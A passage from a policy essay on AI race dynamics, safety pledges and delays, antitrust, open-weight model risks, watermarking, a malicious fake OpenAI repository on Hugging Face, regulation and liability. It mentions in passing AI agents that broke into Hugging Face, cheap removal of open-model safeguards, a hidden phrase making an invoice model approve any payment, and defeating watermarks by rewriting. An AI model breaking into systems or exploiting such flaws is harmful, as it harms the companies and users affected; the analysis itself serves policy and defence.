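| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Teams are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own, because a team that can't tell whether the race is close gains little, on average, from cutting its precautions. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

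Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied states racing to use a dangerous military technology in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They found that information about rivals can lead states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. They also found that a race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of victory. Armstrong and colleagues' race is as decisive as possible, because even the smallest lead always wins.

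Published estimates of the capability lag could therefore calm a race or intensify it. A leader might decide that it has time for more tests if the estimate is three years, and that it does not if the estimate is four months.

### Where the model departs from the AI industry

Several companies sell frontier AI systems at once, and coming second can be very profitable. A real race should therefore be less desperate than the one in the model, which has a single winner. Customers may also pay more for a safer product, whereas in the model every precaution puts a developer at a disadvantage.

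The model is also too optimistic in other ways. In it, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality a careless company in third place can also do serious harm, especially if it publishes its weights. The model also assumes that every team knows its own level of risk and that all teams fear a disaster equally. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the players may not fear a disaster enough. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. This stops happening when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut off.

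The model is therefore useful for working out which way a change pushes, but it can't predict the actual chance of a disaster.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies have let them adjust their requirements in response to what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company do this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

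This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, and it shares the weakness that small additions compound. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams could reach a dangerous equilibrium if each cuts safety a little in response to the others' cuts. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective might slow that process but wouldn't stop it.

The clauses are defensible because, if a rival has already released something just as dangerous, a company that keeps every restriction may lose customers and influence without making anyone safer. But open-weight models make such clauses easy to misuse. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a closed developer could claim that almost any dangerous open release lacks comparable safeguards. A policy should therefore require the company to name the specific danger and publish evidence that the rival model makes it just as great.

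Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a pledge by Anthropic, discussed in June 2026, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The commentator argued that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would refuse.

All of these clauses and pledges are evidence that companies expect pressure, but they don't show how often companies give in to it.

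### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. No particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

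The delay probably sets Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Its modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

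Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up as AI research became automated, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

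Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two".

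Outsiders also can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence of both the original date and the new one. But the delay is probably real, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

The delay doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much money either. Two new models had come out on 9 November, and the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But the MSCI indexes were adding the shares that day, so index funds had to buy them. Nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

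In the race model, a leader can give up some of its lead to work on safety. A company that is a few months ahead loses little by delaying a few days, so such a delay is weak evidence that leaders will resist pressure. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is stronger evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

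OpenAI also slowed down after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused one type of training and its work on the next generation of models. A public failure apparently outweighed the pressure to keep up with competitors, at least for a while.

### The case against monopoly

A lone team in the race model has no reason to hurry or cut any precautions, because it can't lose. This result depends on the team knowing how dangerous its system is and suffering from a disaster as much as everyone else. A real monopolist might underestimate the danger, and its customers would bear much of the harm from wrong medical answers or leaked records.

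A monopolist also has no rivals to expose its faults. Anthropic's staff exposed a rival's faults when they publicly showed how easily they could get past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Suppose each of four rivals has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw in a company's model before criminals do. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

Competition can also lead companies to copy each other's precautions. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI said within a day that it would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei thinks competition for staff helps too. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. In *On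 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks this usually does good but points out that applicants may praise the practice just to get the job.

Regulators are weaker when there is only one company, partly because they have nothing to compare it with. If three companies run a safety test and a fourth calls it impossible, a regulator has good reason to doubt the fourth. A government that depends on a single company may also hesitate to punish it. The Pentagon took more than six months to stop using Claude, even though several other companies made frontier models.

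The largest danger is that one company or government could use advanced AI to gain power over everyone else. Bostrom thinks openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, but he doesn't think it necessarily spreads power evenly. If everyone has the algorithms, the advantage goes to those with the most computing power, who tend to be people and states that are already rich. If computing power is plentiful and only one final idea is missing, a very small group could win by finding it.

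A state monopoly could arise differently, through a government taking over a leading project. If developers are open about what their models can do, the government can more easily see when to step in. Publishing the code makes a state monopoly harder to establish, because more people in more countries then have it.

However, having many developers isn't always safer. If a dangerous technology is easy to use and very hard to defend against, every extra group that has it adds to the risk. Biological weapons may be an example. Bostrom therefore distinguishes a small group capturing the future from the world having some way to make binding joint decisions. People often confuse these outcomes, but someone can reasonably oppose the first and want the second.

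### What competition law allows

Companies could avoid a race by agreeing to take the same precautions. Suppose two teams in the model, with enmity 1 and a lead of 0.1, both agree to complete safety. The leader still wins, and the chance of disaster falls from 90% to zero. But the follower could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.9, which would raise its expected payoff from zero to almost 0.9. The agreement therefore needs inspectors, and providing them is one purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

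A joint slowdown may also be illegal, because competition (antitrust) law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection.

Sharing technical warnings is much safer legally. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers that statement a useful model for AI, but says it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. As a rough guide:

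| What rival companies might do | Likely position in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Warn each other about new attacks and ways to stop them | Probably lawful, since the 2014 statement covers something similar |
| Develop a shared test, with each company deciding alone how to act on the results | Probably lawful if it doesn't shut out other companies |
| Agree to wait 60 days before using new models for research | Uncertain, since it could count as slowing innovation |
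| Agree on release dates or limits on capability | Most at risk |

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports one attempt to legislate an exemption.

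The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks they want protection from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption to talk about safety, and said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

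These positions are partly compatible because Lehane was speaking about conversations, while the legal doubt mainly concerns agreements to slow down. Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.

The EU has no comparable waiver. It stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. According to Constantin, the EU's only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers environmental sustainability.

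There are good reasons to distrust an agreement written by the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect established companies from new ones, and that open models may be those established companies' greatest long-term competitors. An agreement limiting what open-weight developers can publish would be especially suspect if only closed-model companies had written it.

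A law that requires every frontier developer to wait would avoid much of this problem. The companies would not have to agree with each other, and unwilling ones would still have to comply. The law could burden small developers, so it should apply only to models above a stated level of capability. If lawmakers do grant an exemption, it should cover only named safety measures, exclude prices and customers, expire after a fixed time, and let any developer join.

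### Whether open-weight followers make leaders hurry

In the race model, if every team has the same enmity, banning an open-weight developer can leave the leader's safety unchanged. Suppose enmity is 1, a closed rival is 0.1 behind the leader, and the open-weight developer is 0.3 behind. The leader's safety is 0.1 with or without the ban, because the closed rival is the nearer threat.

The answer changes if the open-weight developer is more hostile. If the closed rival's enmity is only 0.2, it would accept a safety level of 0.5 (0.1 ÷ 0.2) from the leader without trying to overtake. An open-weight developer with enmity 1 would accept only 0.3, so it would now limit the leader's safety, rather than the closed rival.

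Statements from people at frontier companies support the idea that followers matter. In the July letter, frontier company employees say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But a Chinese company would create this geopolitical pressure even if it kept its weights secret. Publishing the weights adds commercial pressure, because customers can switch to a cheaper model, as Revolut did, and other developers can build on it.

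The companies' actions are harder to reconcile with this idea. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Anthropic delayed its next model about three months after Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. Both companies slowed down while open-weight developers were close behind, though they might have slowed down more without that competition. Distillation may also weaken the pressure, since followers that train on a leader's answers would probably progress more slowly if the leader slowed down.

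Being behind doesn't necessarily make a follower reckless, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, suggests that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

On this evidence, the closest closed rivals probably affect a leader's month-to-month pace more than open-weight developers do. Open-weight developers matter more for how long the leaders could slow down together. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the Chinese models would catch up in about 6 to 12 months. At best, that matches the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants.

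A longer slowdown would need the followers' cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader can offer only knowledge it has kept back. Once it publishes a model's weights, the follower has them whether or not it accepts the bargain.

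## Tracing, fixing and answering for released models

Suppose many companies use the same AI model to check invoices, and someone finds after its release that a phrase in the small print makes it approve any payment. If the model is closed, the provider can retrain it or block the phrase on its own servers, and nearly every customer gets the fix at once. Customers who insisted on a fixed version to avoid unannounced changes may have to approve the new one first.

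If the weights are public, the developer can only publish a repaired version and ask people to install it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that nothing guarantees they will. Derived models take longer to repair. A company that fine-tuned the old weights on its own invoices has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones, test the result and get its own customers to install it.

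As an invented example, suppose 600 businesses run the original invoice model and 400 run models derived from it. A warning reaches 70% of the people who need it, and 80% of those install the repair, so 56% of the original copies get fixed (0.7 × 0.8). A derived copy gets fixed only if the warning reaches the model's maker (70%), the maker rebuilds the model (say half do), and the customer then hears of the repair and installs it (56%), so about 20% of those copies get fixed (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.56). In total, about 414 of the 1,000 businesses end up with a repaired model. The other 586 may be worse off than before, because a public warning also helps attackers work out which phrase to use.

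### Finding out who runs a model

The developer of a released model often doesn't know whom to warn. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes how Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A programmer who uses Cursor might ignore a warning about Kimi, not realizing that it applies to them. Usage statistics help only a little. In August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of the American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but its records leave out everyone who runs the weights on private machines.

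In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The committees argue, correctly, that an altered and renamed model is much harder to find than a piece of equipment. But Revolut's move to open models suggests that replacing a model can be far cheaper than replacing a phone network. Uren also finds the committees' account of the specific dangers vague.

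The Trump administration has considered making companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The rule is meant to discourage companies from using these models, so it would do little to help them fix flaws. To act on a warning about a flaw, a business needs to know the exact version of its base model, and American models have flaws too. It would be more useful to make every supplier tell its customers the name and version of the base model, wherever it comes from.

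### Hashes, fingerprints and watermarks

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, so a company can confirm its copy is genuine by comparing the copy's hash with the one the developer published. For the same reason, a hash can't identify a model derived from the original.

A fingerprint is a trait that is meant to survive such changes. For example, a developer can train a model to answer ten secret nonsense questions in particular ways. Suppose an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each of those answers. The chance that it would give at least three of the ten is about one in eight million, so the method can work even after fine-tuning has erased most of the answers from a copy. But investigators have to be able to question the suspected copy, which they can't do if a criminal runs it privately.

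A general resemblance between two models is much weaker evidence, because models from companies with no known connection can also make almost identical mistakes.

A watermark identifies a model's output. In one common design, each time the model picks a token, the software uses a secret pattern to divide the possible tokens into two halves and makes the model more likely to choose from one of them, the favoured half. A 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 100 favoured tokens, and fewer than one in ten million such texts would contain 140 or more. If someone rewrites a watermarked text until only 110 favoured tokens remain, the watermark is no longer useful as evidence, because about one in 11 unwatermarked texts would score as high.

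The provider of a hosted model can add a watermark on its own servers, but anyone who runs open weights can leave it out. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, users can also remove labelling built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing them. Since August 2026 the EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, as Help Net Security reports in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Honest businesses can add these marks to the output of an open model, but the absence of a mark doesn't prove that a person wrote something.

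### The fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face

Hosting sites can remove dangerous models, but attackers can also use these sites to spread malicious software. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes a case the company discovered on 7 May 2026. A Hugging Face page imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, using a similar name and copying OpenAI's description almost word for word. The page included a program, loader.py, which downloaded and ran software that steals passwords and other secrets from Windows computers.

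The page was one of the most popular on the site that day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the attacker had almost certainly inflated these figures, so they don't show how many people ran the program.

HiddenLayer reported the page to Hugging Face and published its warning the same day. Fadilpašić reports in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the page and linked malicious pages have since disappeared from the site. Their removal protected later visitors, but not people who had already run the program. HiddenLayer advised those people to assume their computer was compromised, disconnect it from sensitive networks and replace every password and key an attacker could have reached from it.

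The malicious code was in an ordinary program, so a fake application for a closed model could have done the same damage. Some simple precautions help against both. DoorDash told the congressional investigators that it checks model files against hashes, allows only secure file formats and treats model output as untrusted. The hash has to come from the real developer's site, since a fake page can list a hash that matches its malicious file. Secure formats store the weights as plain numbers, with no code to run. But a company has to apply the format rule to every file it downloads, because a safe weights file wouldn't have protected anyone who also ran loader.py.

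A hosting site can also take down a genuine model that turns out to have a serious flaw, or a version without refusals. But it can't delete copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere under another name.

### Sharing incident reports

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had run on open weights on private machines, no provider would have had records to identify them. In late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee say the attackers used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, but knowing which model it was doesn't let anyone switch it off.

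Shared reports can still help other defenders recognise an attack. A report of a flaw in an open-weight model should include the hash of the affected version, any derived models known to have the flaw, and a temporary protection, such as a filter that blocks the phrase on the invoice. Reports are limited mainly because they often arrive late or not at all. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, as Gao reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

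### What the EU exempts

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from all of these requirements except the copyright policy and the summary.

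To qualify, the provider must use a free and open-source licence, must not charge for the model, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't count. Neither does one that requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains. GLM-5.3's licence has a special condition for very large companies that resembles this restriction, so the full model might not qualify.

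The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, even if it is open source. For less capable open models, the Act removes the duty to inform the companies that build on them, although those companies are the ones that most need to know about flaws. Publishing the weights only partly makes up for this, because a company can have the weights without knowing their flaws.

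Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, particularly if the changes take more than a third of the computing used for the original training. If that computing cost $30 million, a company would have to spend more than $10 million on changes to pass the threshold. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars. The threshold therefore covers companies that heavily retrain a model but misses people who make cheap changes that leave it more dangerous.

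### How the EU enforces the rules

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

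An order to withdraw an open model would stop its developer from distributing it, but would not affect copies people have already downloaded. An order to publish a fix might do more good. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The same article describes a channel for companies that build on a model to complain to the Commission about its provider. Businesses that only use the finished product can't use this channel, and the AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers.

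The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. In another set, the office asked about security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. An open-weight developer can answer the monitoring question only in part, because it can watch hosting sites and collect reports of flaws but can't see private use.

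### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California's law covers developers who publish weights, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. The California and New York laws require only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, so a small company could release a very capable model without publishing one.

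An open-weight developer can write a framework and test its model before release as easily as a closed one can, but it is at a disadvantage afterwards. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours, but developers can report only the incidents they learn about. A closed provider with good monitoring might report ten incidents while an open-weight developer whose model did more harm reports two, so regulators should not treat a short list of incidents as proof that a model is safe.

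Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can check whether an open-weight developer ran its worst-case tests properly, how quickly it responds to reports of flaws and whether it publishes fixes, but cannot establish from an audit of the developer how many users have installed those fixes.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would replace the three states' frontier laws with federal rules on safety plans, incident reports and independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, is reworking it so that it overrides only weaker state laws.

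### Washington's position on Chinese models

President Trump ordered the voluntary programme for testing advanced models in June 2026. Officials told companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that it would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited by The Straits Times. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders couldn't check how it worded the exemption.

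The government can still test these models on its own initiative. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared 22 days after that model's weights. The government can use a test after release to warn defenders, but by then it is too late to persuade the developer to wait. The programme is voluntary, so a Chinese developer could have refused to take part anyway, and the main effect of the exemption is that nobody asks it to.

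Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, three American companies that publish weights, are among the signatories of a White House accord on AI. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models and require the Commerce Department to publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, including their safeguards against misuse and any help they give with weapons. It was introduced on 27 August as H.R. 10152, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, as the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans announced in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy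 & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. The sponsor's summary describes work for the Commerce Department but no new duties for developers to trace or repair their models.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They allowed a month for comments but required exporters to register the listed technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

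According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would require a developer to get a licence before exporting a frontier model's weights if the model had at least two trillion weights, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Exports of systems with a high success rate at writing and running malicious code would be banned.

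China's proposed AI export controls would exempt technology that is already public through an open-source release. A commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said that open-source development would also get automatic licences, which allow an export once the company has registered it.

The exemption protects GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, but it would not cover a successor that Z.ai has yet to publish. An automatic licence might cover a successor that falls under the restrictions, but it is less clear what would happen to one good enough at hacking to fall under the ban. If the ban applied to first releases, China would have a legal limit on dangerous open weights that the United States lacks. Until the rules are final, developers also have a reason to publish early, because models that are already public would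 be exempt.

### Who should pay for the harm

When an open model causes harm, the victim might blame the original developer, someone who modified the model, the site or company that hosted it, or the business that used it. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao that it is hard to assign responsibility to any one of them, and that they should share it. But if they share responsibility, each can blame the others, and the victim may get nothing.

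A better starting point is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose the invoice flaw costs 1,000 businesses an average of €2,000 each, or €2 million in total. The developer could have prevented 60% of that loss, or €1.2 million, by spending €300,000 on tests, so it should have run them. Each business could have bought a filter for €1,500, but the filter would have saved it only €1,400, so no business was careless to go without one.

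The answer changes once the developer has published a repair and a clear warning. If installing the repair costs a business €200 and saves it most of the €2,000, a business that ignores the warning for months is responsible for much of its own loss. The same reasoning gives different answers for other kinds of harm:

| What caused the harm | Who could best have prevented it |
| --- | --- |
| A flaw that reasonable tests would have found | The original developer |
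| A flaw that stayed in a derived model after a warning | The company that made the derived model |
| Someone deliberately removed the safeguards | That person, or the developer before release |
| A malicious file on a hosting site | The uploader, then the site once someone had reported it |
| Use for a task that nobody had tested | The business that chose the task |

A host that stores millions of files can scan them and respond to reports, but it can't test every model thoroughly. A host that runs a model for paying customers can filter requests and close accounts, so it should bear more responsibility. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Officials dropped the idea because they feared it would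 stifle innovation. The order would have given victims a company to sue, but it would also have made hosts pay for hidden flaws they had no realistic way to find. Some customers would probably have started running the weights themselves, without any host's filters.

The EU has come closer to a general rule. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is liable for defects in it. A volunteer who shares a small model is therefore unlikely to be liable under the directive, but a person injured by a medical device containing the model can still claim against the device's maker.

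Criminal misuse is the hardest case because the person who removed the safeguards is often anonymous and rarely able to pay. The original developer did not commit the crime and could not have stopped it after the release, but it was the only one who could have kept the weights private. If its own worst-case tests showed that the altered model would give criminals a serious new ability, it should be held responsible for publishing the weights. If it tested carefully and found little added risk, making it pay for every later crime would discourage useful releases without preventing many crimes. A court can tell these cases apart only if the developer has kept its test results and a record of why it decided to publish.
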